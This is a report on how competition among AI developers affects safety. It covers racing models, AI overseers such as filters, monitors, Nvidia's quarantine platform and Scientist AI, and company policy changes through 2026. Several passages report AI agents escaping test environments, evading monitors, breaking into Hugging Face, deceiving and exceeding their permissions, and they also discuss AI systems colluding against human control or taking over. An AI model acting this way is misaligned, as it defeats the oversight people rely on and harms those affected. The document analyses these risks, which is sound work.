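The provider is in a weaker position because it pays for its training before it negotiates the fees, and then gets only part of the gain. If it charges a flat fee, captures half the gain, and has data that transfers moderately well to the agencies' work, it may do only a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately and so have no way to arrange it. As long as they do some training themselves, they make up the shortfall at greater expense, but if the provider does all the training, any shortfall makes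 the chatbots less safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this sense, so the competition that helps safety in Tsoy's model takes place among their customers. The model has only one provider, so it cannot show how a race between developers would affect safety. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with errors such as toxic language and bad advice. For those errors, it gives good reason to expect businesses to demand safer AI systems without being told to.

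### When shared danger restrains competitors

The risk of a disaster that would ruin the companies themselves gives them a different reason for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can adjust how fast they advance their capabilities, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

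Each company can race at full speed or pace, which here means deliberately slowing the growth of its capabilities to match the growth of safety knowledge. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed, *g* = 0.5. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of *α* = 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of *β* = 1. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster than if both pace by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5. If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1. The outcome depends on how these two numbers compare with the danger of racing, which the paper condenses into a single rate.

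- **Danger below 0.5.** The extra growth outweighs the danger even when both companies race, so they can't sustain a slowdown.
- **Danger between 0.5 and 1.** Both companies would do better by pacing together, but a company whose rival will race regardless should race too. Either outcome can last.
- **Danger above 1.** A company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at every opportunity is no longer a stable strategy.

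In an example with a danger of 0.9, each company gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it will do so only if it expects the rival to respond. To support their restraint, each company can pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other stops.

This result is encouraging for the most extreme dangers, but a moderate risk of catastrophe may be too small to restrain anyone. The companies also consider only their own losses, so a product that endangered outsiders but not its makers would give them no reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about losses to outsiders.

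If the companies start with capabilities far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing. Its existing systems would remain dangerous while it waited for safety to catch up, and it would give up too much growth by waiting. Faster progress in safety helps because companies then give up less by pacing. In Gan's model, where each company sticks to one speed, faster safety progress instead leads companies to go faster.

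Secrecy weakens restraint because AI companies keep new models to themselves for a time before release, when rivals can't see how far they have advanced. If one company secretly races for six months while the other develops at half speed for safety, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. With the numbers above, a constant danger of 0.9 and profits that would grow 2.7-fold in a year of joint racing, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that cheating becomes worthwhile once the rival's response is delayed by more than about seven months. That figure is only illustrative, but any mutual slowdown in this middle range of danger has some such limit.

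If the danger is high enough, developers can sustain pacing however long the delay. But when capabilities are hidden, joint racing can also persist at any level of danger, at least by the looser test of stability the paper uses for this case. If a rival will race regardless, a developer that stops racing still faces the danger the rival creates. The paper suggests that embedded evaluators could help by revealing a company's progress before it releases a model.

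Monitoring a rival may not be enough to sustain safety without trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company may suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, improving monitoring can worsen outcomes at first, before further improvements make them better, because a company that can quickly detect a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

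### Whether a large lead makes room for caution

A leader that is far enough ahead might not need its rivals' cooperation. Askell and colleagues note that in a race with no finish line, a front-runner has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed as its lead grows. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead likewise allows more safety. Amodei says the race to the top works best when the leading company pursues it, because that company has more influence over the others. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its principles.

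But a lead is easy to lose. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the front would see a pause by one developer "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he doubts that all the companies would prefer a joint slowdown. Anthropic made a similar point about pausing alone in a statement reproduced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). "It would change who the front-runner is," the company said, but it would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic's rise past OpenAI shows how quickly the order can change.

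Building a large lead also requires speed. Amodei acknowledges that the company in front has the most influence over safety, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. A leader could use its advantage to make time for safety work, but its rivals will have moved closer by the time it finishes. If it then races to rebuild the lead, it gives up some of the time it gained.

### What Amodei conceded

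In September 2026, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a more capable group of misbehaving systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet.

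He described his plan as a way to encourage the race to the top, and in November he wrote that Anthropic's record had vindicated that strategy. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could now be useful.

This is still a large concession. Anthropic could adopt embedded evaluators alone and hope that others would follow, but Amodei wrote that limiting speed would need coordination across the industry and, for some measures, help from governments. Competitors can copy a framework or admit an evaluator without falling far behind, but when a company slows down, its rivals gain most by not doing the same. Leading by example therefore works best for less burdensome practices and worst for delay, which Amodei now considers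 necessary.

It may also make delay harder to put into law. Karnofsky observed that lawmakers prefer to require what companies already do. If so, they had working examples to follow when they wrote rules about safety frameworks, but no company can give them a comparable example of a long slowdown without risking falling behind its competitors.

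## The case for using AI to police AI

Competing companies find delay the hardest safety practice to sustain, and AI overseers appeal to them partly because such systems could provide safety without much delay. In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia launched a system for containing misbehaving AI agents. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, treated AI safety as an engineering challenge and presented the system as a way to make AI safe without slowing progress. AI overseers would be useful even to a company with no rivals, because it would still struggle to hire enough people to watch thousands of agents.

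### How the idea developed

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, called for "AI Guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016). They gave three reasons why people could not oversee AI alone. Many AI systems keep learning after release, so they can stray from their programmers' guidelines. They are often too complex for people to understand, sometimes even for their programmers. And they make many decisions on their own. A self-driving car, for instance, might learn to speed from the drivers around it. The Etzionis wanted a second AI system in the car to check that the first did not learn to break the law. Lecture slides from a University of Washington course that autumn cited their proposal under the slogan that the best defence against a bad AI will be a good one.

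Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who is sceptical about its dangers, made a more combative version of the argument, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes. LeCun argued that if someone built a malevolent AGI, others could build a specialised AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, the specialised AI would win because the AGI would have to use some of its capacity to take over the world. LeCun marked the passage as not really serious, but the condition about computing power matters in practice. OpenAI's overseers have about a fifth of the computing power of the agents they monitor. That may still be enough if recognising misconduct takes less computation than planning it.

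David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, wanted AI systems to police one another as rivals. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he argued that soon only AIs would be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying. People should therefore set AIs against each other, as courts do with lawyers. The rivals would have to be roughly equal in strength. Each powerful AI would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, so that others could hold it responsible for its actions. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

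In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin recounts agreeing with a reader who warned that this could start an AI arms race and would need "rules and referees" (Brin, 2023). Michael Anissimov had raised a more basic problem in reply to a Brin piece discussed in a Foresight Institute commentary. He thought it anthropomorphic to assume AIs would care about an invitation to join human society. The same doubt applies to Brin's rewards, which motivate only an AI that wants them.

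Today's AI overseers resemble the Etzionis' guardians more than Brin's rivals, because a company chooses them, assigns them to particular AI systems and can switch them off. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (August 2026) reported that technology companies were already using AI to oversee AI in many cases. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems a larger part in their safety work as the systems improve.

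### Why people cannot do the work alone

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares AI overseers to police cars. Once criminals have cars, the police need cars to catch them. AI can already find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and repair those flaws in time. Cotra expects a similar need in other fields. Financial auditors may need AI to detect fraud that AI has made subtler, faster and more common, and the public may need AI to filter out highly persuasive propaganda.

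Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each producing 30 words a second. Together they write 1.8 million words a minute. If a person reads 250 words a minute, the company would need 7,200 people reading without a break, or about seven per agent, to read everything.

Unlike a police car, however, an AI overseer takes over some of a person's judgement, so speed alone does not make it a good replacement for that person.

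Executives argued for using AI to police AI in September 2026, after Axios revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had done something problematic, such as escaping test environments or trying to evade monitors. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that executives and researchers wanted AI to help write the limits on agents, stop rogue ones and build safer training environments. One executive compared the problem to keeping a teenager at home at night. A parent can forbid leaving through the doors, the garage or the windows, but would not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through a wall. An AI overseer that could judge unfamiliar actions as they happened would not need a complete list of forbidden ones.

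"We all need to hope that it's an engineering problem," Huang told CNBC, because otherwise nobody could solve it. He took companies' continued advances as a sign that they believed they could solve it. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that companies in a race may keep going even when they expect to end up worse off, so if these companies are racing, their advances don't show that they believe the problem can be solved.

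Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this solution. It has resisted calls for a slowdown, and Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, points out that AI monitoring will increase demand for the kind of chips it sells. An AI developer has to pay for those chips and could use them to build a stronger model instead.

Some critics of the trend still want AI to play a part in oversight. Rishub Jain and other former Google researchers have founded a nonprofit to keep people at the centre of oversight, and Bloomberg describes their plan as a hybrid of AI and humans. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the balance is hard to strike because people slow the work down if they check everything, but may hand AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. A company in a race notices the delays every day, but notices the harm from too little checking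 only if something goes wrong.

### How each kind of overseer works

| Overseer | When it acts | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI auditor** | Before release or after an incident | Reports faults to people | In use |
| **Filter** | Before a request reaches the model, and before the answer reaches the user | Blocks the request or answer | In use |
| **Monitor** | While an agent works | Alerts a person | In use |
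| **Quarantine platform** | While an agent works | Cuts the agent off | Launched by Nvidia in September 2026 |
| **Scientist AI** | Before an agent's action takes effect | Blocks risky actions | In development, with first products planned for 2027 |

The simplest automated audit puts a prepared list of risky requests to a model, scores its answers and compares the scores with limits the company has set. Nvidia recommends such a scan to businesses that adopt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The business then retrains the model to correct the weaknesses the scan finds and adds filters before using it. An AI auditor can also choose each question based on the last answer, as a human interrogator would. Bomey and Sabin report that companies increasingly use AI to stage mock attacks on their own systems. An audit is less informative if the model recognises the test and behaves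 better during it.

A filter sits between the user and the model and blocks requests for forbidden help. If a request passes, the filter also checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Nvidia designed its filters to catch attempts to get round content rules, breaches of a company's policies, and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

Filters can also block people defending against an attack. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate but ran into safeguards on American models. These included Anthropic's Mythos, which limits its answers to certain cybersecurity questions. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

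An agent may work for hours, and each of its steps can look harmless on its own. A monitor therefore rates how suspicious the whole record of its work looks, and alerts a person if the rating passes a level the company has chosen. One of Nvidia's monitoring programs inspects a computer's memory and sorts its findings into "events", which give staff background information, and "alerts", which staff need to investigate or respond to.

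Even a correct alert may come too late. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to check a serious alarm, and an agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time. Nvidia's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a stricter design, in which a person must approve every action that changes something. This prevents some harm that an alert would only report, but the agent can then work no faster than a person can approve its actions.

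Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform removes the wait by cutting agents off automatically. One part, OpenShell, runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gives it only the access its task requires. Nvidia says OpenShell enforces these limits outside the agent, where nothing the model writes can influence them. The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate chip that controls the agent's only route to the AI model behind it. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) explains how Sentry works.

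1. The agent's messages pass through a gateway, which decrypts them and checks them against the access rules.
2. Another program inspects the memory of the agent's environment to check that it is running approved software and that nobody has tampered with it.
3. Specialised AI models classify the messages and look for signs that the agent is drifting from its intended behaviour.
4. If Sentry detects a threat, the chip can contain the agent within milliseconds, and it keeps a record that investigators can check for tampering.

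The milliseconds refer to how long containment takes, and containment depends on how well the platform detects harmful behavior first. If an agent tries to open a forbidden connection, a fixed rule detects the attempt immediately. If it does harm while staying within its permissions, the platform relies on AI models that classify its messages, and they can make mistakes.

In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) compares this approach to web browsers, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its author. Nvidia argues that this security let the internet grow faster, and hopes for the same with agents. But most web pages need little from the rest of a computer, while an agent is useful because it can reach files, accounts and other systems. Tight limits therefore reduce an agent's usefulness more than a web page's.

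### Scientist AI and the choice of a threshold

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes it as a reversal of the usual way to build AI. Large companies train their models to act, persuade and pursue objectives, whereas LawZero wants a system that only understands the world and makes honest predictions about it, with no goals of its own and no drive to survive.

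Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability was above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold for blocking an action is a 1% chance of serious harm. An agent proposes to switch off a security log, and Scientist AI blocks the action because it estimates a 6% chance of serious harm. The agent then proposes to install a program from an unfamiliar website. Scientist AI estimates a 0.4% chance and allows the installation.

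A 1% risk threshold for each action can allow a much higher total risk, because risks add up over many actions. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 0.4% risk of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes such harm is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. To keep the total risk at 1% over 100 actions, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.01%.

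Scientist AI would then block the installation too, although 249 out of 250 such installations would do no harm. It would also have to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, and this ability is hard to verify because serious harm is rare. Every blocked action delays the developer, so a company in a race has a reason to raise the threshold for blocking, and nobody outside would see the change unless the company had to disclose it.

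### Who oversees the overseer?

An AI overseer can fail or misbehave like any other AI system. A second overseer could check the first, but then something would have to check the second, and so on without end.

The Etzionis reply that an overseer need not be as intelligent as the system it oversees. A circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances in a house, but it is reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency. LeCun's specialised AI is similarly narrow, so people can test it more thoroughly and it has fewer abilities to misuse.

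A circuit breaker works because it responds to electric current, which an appliance cannot disguise. Some limits on AI agents are nearly as simple. A person can read OpenShell's rules and check that they forbid a certain connection, so that rule needs no further AI overseer. But fixed rules cover only what somebody thought of, and would miss the teenager's bulldozer. To recognise that a series of permitted actions adds up to theft, an overseer has to understand much of what the agent is doing. The Etzionis accept that the overseer must be too capable for the other system to outwit. The comparison with a circuit breaker weakens as the overseer becomes more capable.

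LawZero hopes to escape this tradeoff with an overseer that is highly capable but has no aims that could turn it against people. If that works, it would address the worry about betrayal but not the one about mistakes. Brin would instead have AIs watch one another, with no final overseer, but that fails if they cooperate. Cotra warns that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries could join forces against both governments, even if their goals differed, partly because similar training may have given both a reason to undermine human control.

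The Etzionis argue that every AI system should have an off switch, and that the people who build and use these systems should have final authority over them. In a race, however, those people have reasons to loosen the controls. They can raise a threshold, widen an agent's permissions or ignore more alarms without changing the overseer. Even a trustworthy AI overseer therefore needs an owner who will let it interfere with the work.

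### Dependence on the leading company

Even a perfectly obedient AI overseer could be dangerous if everyone had to get it from the same company. Cotra notes that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another, so a customer can replace one company's model with another's. She expects that to change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If one company reaches that point three months before its rivals, and its research then runs ten times faster, it will make what used to be 30 months of progress before they reach the same point.

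At that point, there might be no other AI good enough to protect people from the leading developer's AI. In Cotra's example, which uses Anthropic's model, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the armed forces would depend on one company, whose AI might be loyal to its chief executive instead of the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

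LeCun also fears concentrated power, but he blames the people who want to keep AI locked away for security. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than any other. Open models would give people an alternative to the leader's overseers, but in Cotra's scenario, those models would help only if they kept up with the leader.

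Keeping several companies equally capable would avoid dependence on one, and Brin's plan also needs rivals of equal strength. But Cotra points out that a closer race leaves companies less room to make their AI safe, and that deliberately keeping them equal would be difficult. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with nearly equal capabilities take almost no precautions. The conditions that would best allow AI systems to check one another could therefore make each system less safe.

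Cotra is more interested in two other remedies. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a superior AI for itself. This could conflict with holding back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, unless the company stopped using it internally in the meantime. The other would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. Cotra says both would need a third party to verify that the companies complied.

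## What people and companies have done under competitive pressure

The arguments so far assume that people who fear losing a race will skip a test, loosen an overseer's threshold or drop a promise to pause. Two researchers tested part of that assumption by having pairs of strangers race for a prize. The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 is harder to interpret, but it is evidence from actual competition between AI developers.

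### A race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for the experiment they report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing to develop a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, position and accumulated risk.

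Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The table gives a player's payoff.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

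Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 for the rounds and 50 for half the prize, or 59 in total. If one player chooses Unsafe once while the other always chooses Safe, the first finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. That player has a 10% chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is 99.4. If both players always choose Unsafe, each earns 68 but has a 90% chance of losing it all, so the average payoff is 6.8.

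Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last choice. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a model coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

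The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a bigger lead was not associated with more caution.

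The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payoff without risking anything. A trailing AI company doesn't have that protection, because its rushed model can do damage even if the company never catches up.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whatever strategy earns most. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60%, it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90%, it was to open with Safe and then copy. High risk therefore favoured caution, but only as long as the rival was cautious too. The simulation matched the participants best when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour.

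The experiment offers some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking even when the risk endangers only themselves, and that they need not be risk-seeking to do so. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival chose Safe, which is the kind of matching a race to the top needs. But the researchers found these patterns after their own predictions had failed. Each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

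A two-player game of this kind also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test this, Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a second group who developed the technology alone. Real developers answer to boards, customers and regulators, and they watch several competitors whose progress they can only partly see. Their failures can also harm people outside the race, while a setback in the game harmed only the player who suffered it.

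### Shorter tests and looser rules in 2024 and 2025

Companies usually announce their own restraint, while evidence that they have weakened their safety practices tends to come from departing staff, leaks and the change logs of long policy documents. Counting good and bad events would therefore prove little. It is more useful to compare the reason a company gave for each change with other likely reasons, namely pressure from rivals, politics and a new view of the danger.

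Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products," as Felstead recalls. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days.

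In the framework it published that same month, OpenAI gave a technical reason for faster testing, saying that tests had to keep up with more frequent releases. This is a good reason to automate tests, but it doesn't explain why a company should release each model as soon as it can, which competition explains better.

It is harder to judge how much the haste reduced safety. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took experts weeks, so a shorter test may find just as much. A shorter test will be worst at finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, because experts need time to think of those.

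In October 2024, Anthropic extended the period of improvements it allowed to a model before a full assessment from three months to six, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also dropped a rule that it should spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out the model's full abilities, and another that set a fixed safety margin below each danger level. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly. A changed view of how to test could plausibly explain these decisions, although each also gave the company more freedom.

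In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter tier of safeguards to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing its models. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them. Both points may be right, but Anthropic first put the stricter tier into effect that same month, and the log contains no mention of new evidence about insiders. A wish to meet the standard on time seems to explain the change at least as well as a new view of the danger does.

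A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced the clause, it promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level even if it made such an adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause anyway. Its cause is the most obvious of any event in the record, because the clause deals only with competition. Fernández Domingos and Han observed a habit of answering a rival's unsafe move with one's own, and the clause makes that response a written option.

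The same revision changed how OpenAI treated "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It had been part of a category whose danger levels triggered safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a list of risks that needed more research, saying that nobody yet understood them well enough. The company still required a report on safeguards against misbehaviour for any model that reached a danger level in another category. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody telling them to. Uncertainty about the risk can explain the change, but OpenAI could have responded to that uncertainty by tightening its requirements instead of loosening them.

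### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 framework, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI reads this as a commitment to stop both development and release. The third version of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but it withdrew the promise because it expected that it would.

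In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons, including a political climate hostile to regulation and its doubt that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of security, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's remaining reason was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing did not show that the danger was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had become available by the time the trial finished. The race contributes to this problem. If development were slower, a trial of that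 length could finish while its results still applied to the newest models.

Anthropic was more direct with Business Insider, saying the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls competitive pressure too simple an explanation, though not a wrong one, and reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

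Competition best explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise, and politics explains why no law replaced it. A changed view of the danger explains little, because Anthropic never argued that its models were safer than it had thought. The timing also fits with competition as the main cause. The promise barely constrained Anthropic while its models were far from the danger levels that would trigger it, and the company withdrew it once some of them had clearly come close.

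In its place, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes its lead is significant |
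| **Every leading competitor has strong safeguards** | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| **A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the fewest precautions there. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which followed three smaller revisions, still has the appendix on competitors.

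Some limits survived competition. At about the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Axios reported that within days Anthropic's app had risen to the top of Apple's download charts. Customers can see and reward such a refusal. They are less likely to notice when a company keeps a promise to delay, except by finding that its newest model is late.

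### Limits on Mythos, and a framework for the law

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In July, Hugging Face found that Mythos still limited its answers to certain cybersecurity questions.

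The best explanation for this restraint is that Anthropic came to see the danger differently. The company discovered what the model could do, and the government stepped in only after the company disclosed it. Holding back a product loses sales to competitors, but it sets a developer back less than pausing research would, because the developer can keep using the model for its own work and rivals cannot train their models on its answers.

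The following month, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework alongside its existing one to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Union's code. Politics almost fully explains this event, which is true of no other event in the record. But OpenAI's older framework also contains practices that no law yet requires, which remain exposed to competitive pressure.

### How long OpenAI stopped

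After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using its leading models for any research in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It later paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

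OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to signs that Astra, its next model, might have critical hacking abilities. It had restricted its research immediately after the break-in and raised its assessment of Astra on 7 August. Both steps came before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, so his threat does not explain why the measures began. It may have affected when and how OpenAI announced them. TechSpot pointed out that the announcement, on 18 August, came just over a week after the threat.

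A change in how OpenAI's leaders saw the danger therefore best explains the pause, and that change seems to have come from experience. Altman told reporters that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had been one of the industry's leading advocates of faster development, and years of written warnings had not led OpenAI to stop training.

The treatment of Astra shows how much a framework can leave to the judgment of the company that wrote it. OpenAI's 2025 rules required it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, many Astra workloads were on hold, but some training and testing continued under new security requirements. The rules allow this because the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate.

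Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, though Anthropic had held back Mythos four months earlier for much the same reason. OpenAI's slowdown did not last long. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

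Astra was on the market by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That was at most five weeks after OpenAI first judged that the model might be critical. People used Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so even a short delay was expensive.

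OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that Astra had tested, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original, which dated largely from December 2023, obsolete for AI that could hack on its own. The measures it had announced by then were stricter than the old ones. But OpenAI was the second leading developer in six months to rewrite its framework as its models approached the framework's upper levels. The first, Anthropic, had used its rewrite to drop its promise to pause.

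### A shelved model and six weeks' delay

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

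This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, and the test results explain the decision better than politics does. Competition may even have helped, because businesses have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A company would find it harder to shelve a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

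On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run of the kind OpenAI had paused in the summer. Ideally, these documents would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

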